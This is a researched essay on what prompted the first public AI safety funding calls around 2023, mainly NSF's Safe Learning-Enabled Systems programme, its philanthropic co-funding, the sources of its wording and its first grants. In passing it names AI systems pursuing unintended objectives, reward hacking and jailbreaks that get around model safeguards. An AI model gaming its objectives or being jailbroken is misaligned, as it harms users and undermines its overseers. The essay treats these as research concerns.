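# What triggered the first government funding calls for AI safety research, around 2023

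## What a dedicated funding call is, and the order of events

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether they fail in unfamiliar conditions, people misuse them, or they pursue goals that nobody intended. Around 2023, governments began to invite researchers to apply for public money reserved for this subject. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds most academic computer science, opened the first such programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), on 27 February 2023. It offered $20 million, funded jointly by the NSF and two private philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, turned the taskforce into a safety institute that November, and opened the institute's first competition for research grants in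 October 2024.

The American dates fit poorly with a common explanation for the first calls, which is that ChatGPT startled the public, leading scientists warned that AI might cause human extinction, and governments responded with money. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and NSF published its call 89 days later, which is very little time for a federal agency to design a programme, agree terms with outside partners and clear the text. The best-known warning, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, appeared on 30 May 2023, three months after the call. In Britain, both the release and the warning came well before the first grants competition, so the explanation could still be right there.

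### What counts as a dedicated call

A dedicated funding call is a public invitation to apply for research money, with AI safety as its stated purpose rather than one theme among many.

SLES fits the definition. NSF opened it with a solicitation, the agency's name for the document that sets a call's scope, budget, rules and deadlines. A learning-enabled system has machine-learning components, as a self-driving car does. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded proposals on such systems unless they also focused on safety. It also excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly as a by-product of better scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy.

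General AI programmes do not count as dedicated calls, however large they are. In May 2023 NSF and its partners announced $140 million for seven new National AI Research Institutes, seven times the SLES budget. Ethical and trustworthy AI was one aim, alongside cybersecurity, climate change, brain research, education and public health. The law that authorised the institutes calls for a component on ethics and safety, but a team could win this money with a proposal mainly about agriculture or education. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), which invited the next round of applications that August, again organised the competition by themes.

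Government agencies had also funded related research well before 2023, on robustness (whether a model keeps working when its inputs change or someone tampers with them), verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and trustworthy autonomy (whether people can rely on drones, robots and driverless vehicles). Much of this was safety research under other names, but it falls outside the definition because the funders stated a different purpose, such as dependable software or vehicles fit for a particular job. The hardest case to classify is Assured Autonomy, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2017 to establish the safety of vehicles and other machines with learning components. NSF's call was wider. It covered general-purpose learned models as well as machines, and its list of dangers included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives",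 a central worry in AI safety. Excluding Assured Autonomy is still a judgement, and someone using a broader definition could date the first American call several years earlier.

The British £100 million fails the definition for another reason. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the UK government earmarked the money for AI infrastructure and procurement in public services, and did not invite research proposals.

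### The bodies involved

NSF distributes federal research money by competition, mostly to universities. Its computer science directorate ran SLES. The two philanthropies contributed money to the programme, but NSF managed the peer review and made the award decisions. The philanthropies could observe the process and read unattributed reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid.

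The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the allied foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had supported AI safety for years before NSF did. For instance, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for one professor and three graduate students in *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). It explained in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that it makes such grants because of the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process".

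The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is an American non-profit whose mission, according to Zuckerman's *Statement on AI Risk*, is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI. It published the extinction statement, which asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAIS says that it also helped to initiate SLES, a less public role.

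The UK taskforce began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the industry's term for large models adaptable to many uses. Ministers first mentioned it in March 2023 and gave it the £100 million in April. They later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023 they made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". At first the institute mainly tested companies' models. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and it describes its systemic AI safety grants competition as the first grant scheme it delivered. Systemic AI safety research focuses on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, rather than on the models themselves.

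Two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, helped the AI Safety Institute run the competition: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which mostly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. In the institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the research funders administered the review, and the institute, which had the specialist interest in AI safety, made the final choice. This division of labour resembles the American one with the roles reversed.

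### From a call to a grant

A funder first publishes a text that sets out the subject, the money and the rules, and researchers then have a few weeks or months to write proposals. For SLES they had 88 days before the first deadline, 26 May 2023, and a second deadline followed on 16 January 2024. Outside experts then review the proposals, and NSF usually consults three to ten of them on each one. A programme officer weighs their advice and recommends which proposals to fund, and a division director acts on the recommendation, ideally within six months of the deadline. Only a grants officer can then commit the agency's money, after a further check of budgets and policy. NSF (2023) announced the first SLES awards on 31 October, a little over five months after the deadline. The British institute added a sift before the main panel and reserved the right to decide part of the shortlist by lottery.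 Before a call is published, the funder drafts it, negotiates with partners and looks for room in a budget, and these steps leave far fewer public records.

### The dates

Two of the dates below are less exact than the rest. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wrote in a forum post, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, that the NSF call came "After a year of negotiation", which puts the start of the talks in early 2022. The date for the first British grants is the one the UK government set in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The grants had certainly been awarded by 9 May 2025, when King's College London reported two of them in *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025).

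| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Negotiation of the NSF programme begins |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 27 February 2023 | NSF publishes the SLES solicitation |
| 24 April 2023 | UK government announces £100 million for the UK taskforce |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 31 October 2023 | NSF announces the first SLES awards |
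| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 15 October 2024 | UK government opens the UK grants call |
| February 2025 (scheduled) | First UK grants |

### Four tests for a trigger

A trigger is an event without which a call would not have been issued when it was or in the form it took. An event can meet this definition by hurrying a call that was coming anyway or by changing its subject, even if the call would have existed without it. Because the definition is counterfactual, no single document can establish whether an event was a trigger. Long-running conditions, such as a decade of progress in machine learning, may also have been necessary, but they cannot explain why a call appeared in a particular month. There are four kinds of evidence: whether the event came early enough, whether insiders name it, whether the call's wording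 reflects it, and where the money came from.

Timing is the most reliable of these tests for ruling out triggers. The extinction statement cannot have triggered SLES, because the solicitation was already three months old when the statement appeared. An event shortly before a call is less likely to have triggered it than it seems, since most of the drafting may have been done earlier, though the event could have sped up the release or changed a paragraph. Showing that an event came before a call proves very little, because the British competition did not depend on most of what happened before October 2024. The test also requires knowing when work on a call began, and agencies normally publish only the date it finished.

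The starting date for SLES rests on testimony from Hendrycks, whose year of talks would have begun about nine months before ChatGPT's release. People who take part in a negotiation know about meetings and drafts that never become public, but Hendrycks is also an interested witness. His own organisation claims a share of the credit, and he was publicly thanking a funder when he called Open Philanthropy's support "essential". An NSF official might describe the same year differently and give more weight to plans inside the agency. Testimony from bystanders is much weaker evidence. One reader who commented on *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* mentioned the call alongside "Sydney", the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had just been in the news, as signs that AI safety was becoming a respectable subject. The post itself dated the negotiation to well before either chatbot,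 but the comment could easily lead someone to suppose that the chatbots brought about the call.

NSF's description of the SLES programme doesn't mention ChatGPT or generative AI, the family of systems that produce text and images. When NSF announced the awards eight months later, it listed generative AI among the technologies the programme was meant to make safe, and it named ChatGPT in its summary of a Harvard project. This is some evidence that the original text took shape before chatbots dominated the discussion. I would not rely on it heavily, because agencies prefer neutral technical prose and may leave out the event that prompted them, while press officers like to attach a famous name to work that began for other reasons. The solicitation's opening line also does little to identify the trigger, because it says that AI systems are rapidly growing in size and acquiring new capabilities,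 which was as true two years earlier as it was in February 2023.

Funding records show who was willing to pay for a call, and they are harder to embellish than people's recollections. Open Philanthropy, a donor with a long-standing interest in the subject, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for SLES, a quarter of the programme's $20 million, and classed it under its work on risks from advanced AI. The grant doesn't show who approached whom, or whether NSF would have run a smaller programme on its own. The British case is more complicated because ministers announced money at several points and for different purposes. The £100 million announced in April 2023 was for infrastructure and procurement. The £8.5 million for research grants, which is the sum that matters for what triggered the British call, was announced more than a year later, on the second day of the Seoul summit, as Computer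 Weekly reported in *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*.

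## How the NSF programme was negotiated before ChatGPT

The early 2022 start date for the SLES talks is inferred from Hendrycks's phrase "year of negotiation". He did not say when the first meeting took place or who attended, and he may have been rounding from ten months or fourteen. But even half a year of talks would have started in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

The Center for AI Safety (2023) also claimed, in a newsletter at the end of that year, that it had "helped initiate and advise" the NSF fund. Outside groups often advise agencies, sometimes when plans are already well advanced. Initiating a programme is a much stronger claim, and the Center made it in one sentence at the end of a paragraph on its policy work, without dates or names. Hendrycks directs the Center, so the newsletter does not independently confirm his account.

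The donor's other grants fit the early date. In April 2022, about when the talks would have begun, Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 for work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend (*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, 2022). So it could already pay researchers without NSF. A partnership could offer it additional public money, established peer review, and the attention of academics who would never have applied to a philanthropy. These motives are plausible guesses, since the donor's public note on the NSF grant gives only the grant's purpose.

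### The rival account

Some of the researchers closest to SLES trace it instead to the need for safe operation in autonomous control and robotics. On 26 February 2025 Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, brought the programme's grant-holders together with other safety researchers for a workshop. According to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), this need "was the catalyst" for SLES. The report names Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners but does not mention CAIS or a negotiation. It treats chatbots and medical advice as a broader class of applications where safety is harder to define, and gives that difficulty as the reason for the workshop.

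This account deserves some weight because Jie Yang and Anindya Banerjee, two of the four NSF programme officers listed as contacts for the call, attended the workshop. Their attendance doesn't show that they wrote or approved the sentence about the catalyst. The participants also had reasons to see their own subjects as the programme's origin, as people funded by a programme tend to do. According to *Science of Safe AI*, most SLES investigators came from control theory (the mathematics of keeping a machine on course), cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) or formal methods (the mathematics behind verification). Alur's university had a share in two of the first eleven projects NSF announced.

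*Science of Safe AI* also describes the call more narrowly than NSF wrote it. NSF had written that ensuring "system safety" takes more than accuracy, efficiency and scalability. The report repeats that sentence almost word for word, but replaces "system safety" with "safety of autonomous systems" and presents this concern as the programme's motive. The original call listed healthcare, criminal justice and finance alongside autonomous machines. It also covered "foundational" learned systems, which developers can adapt to many uses.

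The two accounts are mostly compatible. Hendrycks was describing how long the programme took to arrange and who helped pay for it, while the workshop report gives a reason for NSF's interest in the subject. NSF could easily have spent a year negotiating with outsiders about a problem that its robotics researchers already cared about. The accounts do differ on who had the idea. NSF may already have been planning a programme because of concern about robots when CAIS and the donors joined, or CAIS may have brought the proposal and NSF staff may have found it attractive because of its relevance to robotics. Both sides probably wanted stronger evidence of safety than test scores could give, with the donors thinking mainly of advanced AI and much of NSF's research community thinking of vehicles and robots.

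### Where the call's language came from

The wording of the call supports this reading, because it draws on two earlier research agendas. One of them, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), appeared seventeen months before the call. It proposed research on making models withstand rare events and attacks, monitoring them for hazards, aligning their objectives with human values, and reducing dangers in the networks and institutions around them. Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, acknowledged fellowships from NSF and Open Philanthropy, so he had ties to both future partners before any talks on SLES.

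The other agenda came from defence engineering. DARPA (2017) used the term "learning-enabled autonomous systems" when it announced Assured Autonomy. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour depends on knowledge it acquires and updates through learning. A machine with one or more such components is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system. NSF's definition keeps this structure but does not require the system to be a physical machine.

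| Phrase or idea in the NSF call | Counterpart in Hendrycks and colleagues | Counterpart in DARPA's programme |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems grow, gain capabilities and enter high-stakes settings | Almost the same sentence, at the start of the abstract | No close match |
| More than "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" | "beyond just accuracy, speed, and scalability" | No close match |
| "Pointwise" evaluation gives limited coverage | The same word and the same complaint | Similar complaint about road trials, in other words |
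| "Unknown unknowns" and tail risks | Both phrases | Concern about rare, severe events |
| "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | "Competent errors" | No close match |
| Reverse-engineering and inspecting learned models | Inspecting models for hidden functions | No close match |
| "Learning-enabled" systems and components | Not used | Central term |
| Precise safety specifications backed by evidence | Brief discussion of robustness certificates | Central aim |

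"Unknown unknowns" and "tail risks" were familiar in defence and finance long before 2021, so their appearance in both texts is weak evidence of borrowing. The opening sentence is much stronger evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that machine-learning systems were "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and entering high-stakes settings, and the call makes the same three points in the same order and in nearly the same words. Together with the unusual word "pointwise", this makes coincidence very unlikely. Someone who worked on the call probably had the paper, or a text derived from it, to hand. That person may have been Hendrycks, but an NSF officer who had read the paper could also have borrowed the language.

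The borrowing also weakens the case for ChatGPT as the trigger. The call's first sentence had been in print in almost the same form for over a year before ChatGPT existed, though a reader in February 2023 could easily have taken it for a response to the chatbot. The 2021 paper responded to what it called "recent large-scale models". One of its examples was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, without specific training. Language models therefore influenced the call, but through research that preceded the public excitement.

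The phrase "competently achieving unintended objectives" introduces a worry that is less familiar in vehicle engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. The assistant still works, and it would pass a test of whether it can complete a booking. They also warned that the objective a designer writes down may differ from the one a system pursues. Interest in reverse-engineering models follows from the same concern, because inspecting their internal workings might expose an unwanted objective that ordinary testing misses.

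These ideas had spread beyond Hendrycks's circle by then, which weakens the inference from this phrase alone. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) surveys ways to test and certify such systems. Wigness worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the survey cites Assured Autonomy as an investment in the field. It also covers reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. The three complained that most AI safety research studied agents in artificial environments, not physical robots. An engineer drafting the NSF call could have picked up a concern about unintended objectives from work like this rather than from CAIS.

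NSF took much of its standard of proof from the engineers' assurance tradition, though much of its description of the danger came from the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. It required every proposal to include a section on the system's components, state the environmental assumptions under which safety would hold, and explain how the team would check the result. DARPA had likewise wanted evidence that a system could meet "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". Hendrycks and colleagues, however, expected the safety practices developed for ordinary software to carry over poorly to machine learning, because engineers cannot read a learned model's instructions or fix its errors with a short patch.

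NSF adopted only part of the 2021 agenda. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which took up a large part of Hendrycks and colleagues' section on robustness. The call also doesn't use the word "alignment", though it includes part of the idea. These differences suggest that CAIS did not simply supply a text for NSF to publish.

NSF's exclusion of projects that improve safety mainly as a by-product resembles Hendrycks's later work. In June 2022, probably during the talks, Hendrycks's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gave researchers a checklist for judging their own projects. One question was whether a project advances safety "as a consequence of" advancing other capabilities, and a yes could count against it. In his forum post, Hendrycks described NSF's rule as a ban on research with high "capabilities externalities", meaning side effects that make AI more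 powerful. The rule is narrower, because a tool for understanding models could qualify even if it also helped engineers build stronger ones, as long as its safety benefit did not come mainly from better scores. If CAIS argued for the broader test, NSF accepted only part of it.

### How private money entered a federal call

Under the U.S. Code's *General authority of Foundation*, NSF may receive and use donated funds only if the donor imposes no restriction beyond their use for one or more of NSF's general purposes. The one exception lets donors fund specific prize competitions in basic research. On its page for donors, NSF describes contributions as unconditional gifts. It may refuse them on public policy grounds, and it generally refuses money from anyone who does business with the agency or hopes to.

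A grant for one named programme does not fit easily with these terms. Open Philanthropy described its $5 million as support for SLES, which would "regrant the funds" to research projects. The parties probably agreed on the programme before any money was transferred. NSF would have decided to run a competition that served its general purposes, and the donors would then have contributed without attaching a legal condition. This is an inference, because the call does not reproduce the agreement or cite the legal power NSF used. If it is right, it helps explain why the negotiation took so long. A donor that cannot attach conditions to a gift has to settle everything it cares about beforehand, including the subject, the exclusions and its access to information.

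NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years, subject to the availability of funds, on about nine awards a year. A $5 million gift would cover a quarter of that budget, or four or five of the roughly eighteen awards. NSF required grant-holders to acknowledge the donors, and its sample acknowledgement refers to funds "provided to the National Science Foundation" by the two philanthropies. The donors therefore gave their money to NSF, which combined it with federal money, rather than directly to universities.

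NSF kept control of the awards and barred the donors' employees from taking part in proposals, even through letters of support. But the donors had access to the proposals, the unattributed reviews and the panels' summaries. After the awards, NSF would share with them information from each project's annual and final reports.

### The precedent with Amazon

NSF had already tried co-funding in a related field through Fairness in AI, a programme run with Amazon that supported research on bias, transparency and accountability in AI systems. NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, published by the American engineering society ASME. Amazon's planned share was half, compared with a quarter for the SLES donors.

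The arrangement drew criticism because Amazon sold the kind of AI systems that fairness researchers might criticize. In a statement carried by AIwire (2019), NSF replied that the collaboration protected the integrity of the research and that it expected the results to be widely accessible. It also pointed out that its solicitation gave Amazon no role in selecting proposals. A writer at the technology site Packt Hub asked what role Amazon was playing if it only provided part of the money, and called a provision for Amazon's advisers to host student interns "a bit dicey". In Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), NSF's Henry Kautz confirmed that only the agency chose the winners. Amazon sent its contributions separately and offered the researchers consultation.

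Amazon kept its money more separate from NSF's than the philanthropies did. It paid its share of each joint award through its own funding instrument, and the award budgets NSF lists exclude that share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. The SLES donors could read the proposals submitted to their programme. According to Packt Hub, NSF gave Amazon only summary figures, such as the number of proposals and how many fell into each review category.

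There was precedent for SLES accepting a private partner and denying that partner a vote, but SLES gave its donors a closer view of the applicants. That may be easier to defend for a philanthropy with no product to protect than for a company whose competitors or critics might apply. But a philanthropy that makes grants in the same field can use what it reads, for instance to find promising researchers whom NSF has turned down, though nothing in the call shows that the donors did this.

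### Could the donors steer public science?

A donor can influence a public programme without choosing any of the grant winners, by offering a minority of the money for a subject it favours when the agency commits the rest. The planned SLES budget had three dollars from NSF for each dollar from the philanthropies. NSF could have spent its share on other computer science, and neither voters nor Congress had asked for this particular programme. On this view, the important decision was the choice of topic, which NSF made before reviewing any proposals.

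The donor's ties to CAIS add to the concern. Open Philanthropy supported CAIS in November 2022, when the talks were probably under way. It gave CAIS another $4,025,729 in general support in April 2023, two months after the call opened, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023). Open Philanthropy therefore funded both the public programme and the group that says it helped to initiate it. General support isn't payment for work on SLES, and donors often support several organisations that share their aims. But CAIS was not independent of the donor when it advised NSF to take AI safety seriously.

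NSF's safeguards address part of this objection well. The donors could not vote on proposals, their employees could not benefit from the awards, and outside experts judged the applications under NSF's usual criteria of intellectual merit and benefit to society, plus criteria specific to SLES. The call also carried both donors' logos, so the public could see the arrangement. The first awards show little sign of favouritism, since most went to work on autonomy, control and verification, and few to work on the general AI systems that most concerned the donors.

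None of these rules covers the drafting of the call, though, because they took effect only once its subject and exclusions were fixed. The borrowed language suggests that the donors' side of the field had its largest influence before then. The main protection at that stage was NSF's freedom to refuse the gift or insist on its own terms, which it seems to have used, given the engineering requirements and the exclusion of work on adversaries. The objection is therefore right about who helped to set the agenda, but has much less support as a claim about who won the grants. How much this influence on the agenda matters depends partly on whether NSF should have been funding AI safety anyway. Many researchers with no tie to the donors thought it should, including many in robotics and verification.

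### Would the call have existed without the gift?

Hendrycks's message thanking the donor for its "essential" support is the most direct evidence that the call depended on the gift. NSF's share of the budget is evidence against this, since an agency able to find $15 million for the subject could in principle have run a smaller programme alone. But many subjects compete for an agency's limited budget, and an outside contribution can raise the priority of one. Federal budgets also change slowly, so the donor's money may have mattered more for the timing than its share suggests.

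Even without Hendrycks and the donors, NSF would probably have supported more research on safe robots and vehicles, since it had an active community of researchers in the area and DARPA had set a precedent. NSF would have been much less likely to issue a separate call in February 2023 that also covered general-purpose models, reverse-engineering and unintended objectives. The testimony, the money and the wording all connect these features to Hendrycks and the donors, but the testimony and the wording both trace back to Hendrycks, so they count for less than two independent sources would.

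On this evidence, the negotiation, including the gift, more likely than not meets the definition of a trigger. The evidence that the gift alone was a trigger is weaker, because nobody has shown what NSF would have done if it had received the same advice but no money. An internal NSF plan from before 2022 for a safety programme of similar scope would be strong evidence against both conclusions.

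## What the NSF call asked for and whom it funded

NSF's engineering requirements for proposals seem to have influenced who won the money more than the wider worries about advanced AI that it described. Researchers who already knew how to specify a safety property and check whether a machine met it won most of the first round of grants.

### Safety from end to end

NSF told every applicant to explain how a system would be safe "end-to-end". It let applicants decide exactly what that meant, but engineers usually use the term for a claim about the whole system in use rather than a single part. A self-driving car, for example, has a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, a planner that decides how to respond, and brakes. Even if the network is right on 99.9% of test images, the car may still hit someone, because the errors may all occur on dark, wet streets, where the car also takes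 longest to stop.

A claim about the whole car often takes the form P(harm | E) ≤ δ, which means that the probability of a stated harm is at most δ as long as the surroundings meet a stated set of conditions E. When δ is small, such a claim is hard to support by testing alone. After n independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take roughly three million trials without a failure, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

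NSF therefore asked for analysis backed by experiments, mathematical proof, or both. It acknowledged that verifying a learned component for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". Researchers would often have to rely instead on data generated systematically from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments, then monitor the system after release for unforeseen hazards. NSF would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their system was safe in unpredictable surroundings and support that explanation with rigorous evidence.

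### Four compulsory sections

Applicants had fifteen pages to describe their project. If a proposal lacked any of four labelled sections, NSF returned it without review. The right-hand column below shows how an imaginary team building a drone to inspect power lines might have filled in those sections.

| Section | What NSF required | What the drone team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The parts of the system, and why they suit it | A neural network finds cables in camera images, because nobody can write rules for how a cable looks in every light |
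| Rationale | A plain-language account of what safety means here, and why it is critical | The drone stays two metres from every cable, because contact could start a fire |
| Safety Plan | The conditions under which the property holds, and a technique for establishing how far it holds | Winds are moderate and the lens is clean; software calculates the chance of flying too close |
| Validation | Tests of the technique in simulation, on prototypes and on real or scaled-down systems | Thousands of simulated flights, then real flights along a disused line |

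Reviewers judged proposals on these four points as well as on NSF's usual criteria. A robotics group could fill in the sections fairly easily, since its field already describes safety in terms of distances, speeds and forbidden regions. Someone studying whether a language model might deceive its users would have found the Rationale and the Safety Plan much harder, because researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of deception. Such a project was still possible, since NSF allowed an "empirically-based" notion of safety in place of a mathematical one, but the applicants would have had to develop more of the argument themselves.

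### What NSF would not fund

Some exclusions removed work with no safety content. A team that applied a standard image classifier to chest X-rays, without asking how it would behave on patients unlike those in its training data, was out of scope, as was a team that wanted to make delivery drones choose faster routes.

The rule against safety as a by-product was more restrictive. If researchers collected ten times as many street photographs, trained a larger pedestrian detector and halved the number of people it missed, fewer people would get hurt. The project would still not qualify, because the whole benefit would come from better accuracy on a standard task. A project that taught the same detector to recognise unfamiliar fog and slow the car would qualify, even if its accuracy did not change. NSF gave no reason for the rule, but a plausible one is that companies already have commercial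 reasons to improve accuracy, so public money would add little. The rule is hard to apply because a better estimate of a model's uncertainty can also improve its accuracy, and reviewers had to decide which benefit was primary.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. A project to protect a car from someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool its camera would be ineligible, but a project on stop signs half covered by snow would qualify. Projects could still include adversarial methods, which engineers often use to search for the worst conditions a system might meet. One of the first grants went to a project with "Adversarial scenarios" in its title.

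This exclusion removed a large part of language model safety research. Much of that research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and a jailbreak requires someone trying to cause trouble. NSF probably wanted to avoid overlap with its existing computer security programme, though it did not say so. Mistakes by well-meaning users remained in scope, because NSF listed "reliability under human error" among its notions of safety.

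### The money and the first eleven projects

NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 over up to three years, and Synergy grants of $800,001 to $1.5 million over up to four years. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and up to four Synergy awards at each of the two deadlines. All nine awards at their maximum sizes would have cost $10 million, the budget for each year.

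Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply. This excluded the companies that were building the largest models and employed many of the people who studied their safety. Each investigator could join only one proposal per deadline and hold a leading or senior role on at most two awards during the programme.

In the first round, NSF spent $10.9 million on eleven projects, slightly more than planned and an average of just under $1 million each. The table sorts the projects by main subject.

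| Subject | Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and vehicles | Princeton | Monitor self-driving cars and home robots, and intervene when they act unsafely |
| Robots and vehicles | Illinois Urbana-Champaign, South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes and obstacles |
| Robots and vehicles | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Connect the design of a system with what it meets in use |
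| Robots and vehicles | Virginia | Stress-test driving software with rare but realistic scenarios, then repair it |
| Robots and vehicles | Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta | Verify the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain environments |
| Power systems | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Keep learning-enabled power systems safe during rare events |
| Reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Provide safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error |
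| Reinforcement learning | Pennsylvania | Combine trial-and-error learning with precise safety specifications |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Wisconsin-Madison | Detect data unlike the data a model learned from |
| Generative AI | Harvard | Develop theoretical assurances for systems like ChatGPT |
| Generative AI | UCLA, Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Verify and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences |

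The categories overlap. The Pennsylvania project on reinforcement learning included robotics researchers and could have gone in the first group, and the UCLA project is under generative AI here mainly because of its title. But on any reasonable sorting, robots and vehicles form the largest group, and only two of the eleven projects are mainly about models that generate text or other content. The applicants wrote their proposals between February and May 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain why so few projects were about such models.

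Two of the projects on autonomous machines show what the engineers meant by a guarantee. The University of Illinois describes its part of one project as a "data-enabled Simplex", which protects a system by transferring control. In the classic Simplex design, a simple controller that engineers trust takes over whenever a more capable but less predictable one brings the machine too close to danger. Safety then depends on the simple controller and the switch, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller on its own.

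The Nebraska and Augusta team wanted to check the learned parts themselves. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a plan for a new specification language based on temporal logic, which expresses rules about what must happen over time, such as "the car never leaves its lane before the junction". The team would build software that gives both a yes-or-no answer and a numerical measure of safety, and try it on small-scale autonomous cars. Augusta received $270,913 for its part of the work, scheduled from December 2023 to November 2026.

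### A walking robot that learns from its falls

The best-documented project of the first round is by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who wanted to make a four-legged robot reliable in a search-and-rescue scenario, on unpredictable terrain and in bad weather. According to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), they used "end-to-end" to mean the life of the system, from design through deployment and back again, while other researchers use it to mean the whole machine rather than its parts.

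They start with "known unknowns", the problems a designer can predict. They vary the robot's training environments, pick out the worst conditions they expect it to meet, and train it to cope with those. They also want a theory of which data are most useful for safety. A robot that walks on flat ground all day produces a lot of data but learns little about falling. Its designers can learn far more about preventing slips from a single slip on a patch of oil. Matni said the field had no quantitative theory for telling these two kinds of data apart.

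Once in use, the robot will meet conditions that nobody planned for. The researchers want it to recognise when this happens, and then to balance staying safe against learning more about the new hazard. The designers add what it learns to the next round of training. "I'm okay with losing a few robots", Matni said, as long as the robot eventually succeeds in its environment. He expected that enough rounds would provide the data needed to characterise even the unknown unknowns.

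This seems a sensible way to improve a machine that can fall over repeatedly without much damage. It is much less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure could do lasting harm, which is the case that most troubles people who worry about advanced AI. Repeating the loop also cannot rule out further surprises, since a robot that has survived a hundred strange environments may still encounter a new one.

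This project concerns a robot walking over rough ground. Mallon, however, opens her article on it with ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Adobe's Firefly as reasons for the public to care about reliability, so a reader could easily conclude that the chatbots had prompted the grant.

### Harvard's project on generative AI

The Harvard researchers' project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, sought mathematical assurance that a system "will not stray" from its intended behaviour. NSF summarised the method as rigorous ways of deploying AI, with "sustainable checks and fail-safes" for generative systems.

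A fall is easy to define for a walking robot, and sensors can detect one. Intended behaviour is much harder to define for a system that answers questions on any subject, because a reply may be false, insulting or dangerous depending on who reads it. A theorist has to choose a definition precise enough for a proof, but one that is easy to work with may leave out what people care about.

Suppose a generative model gives an unacceptable answer once in a thousand replies, and a separate checker misses one bad answer in a hundred. If the two kinds of error were independent, a bad answer would reach a user once in 100,000 replies. But the model's worst answers may also be the most persuasive, and the checker may miss nearly all of those. A real guarantee would need a bound on the checker's errors for the answers the model actually gives, including in conversations unlike any its designers tried.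 This example only illustrates the problem, and the Harvard team may have approached it quite differently.

The UCLA and Illinois project came closest to the language of alignment research. NSF's summary says the project will produce algorithms to assess AI programs under various scenarios and will help to "align AI systems with human values and societal norms".

### The second round

NSF does not seem to have announced a list of winners or a total for the second round, although it did for the first in 2023. If it kept to the planned $20 million, about $9.1 million remained after the first round. The call made all funding subject to availability, so actual spending may have differed.

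Individual award records describe two of the projects, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University leads a project on testing and repairing the software of self-driving cars and delivery drones in near-collisions. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, a record on a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, says the safety of such vehicles is hard to ensure because their software has many interacting modules and the number of possible traffic scenarios is enormous.

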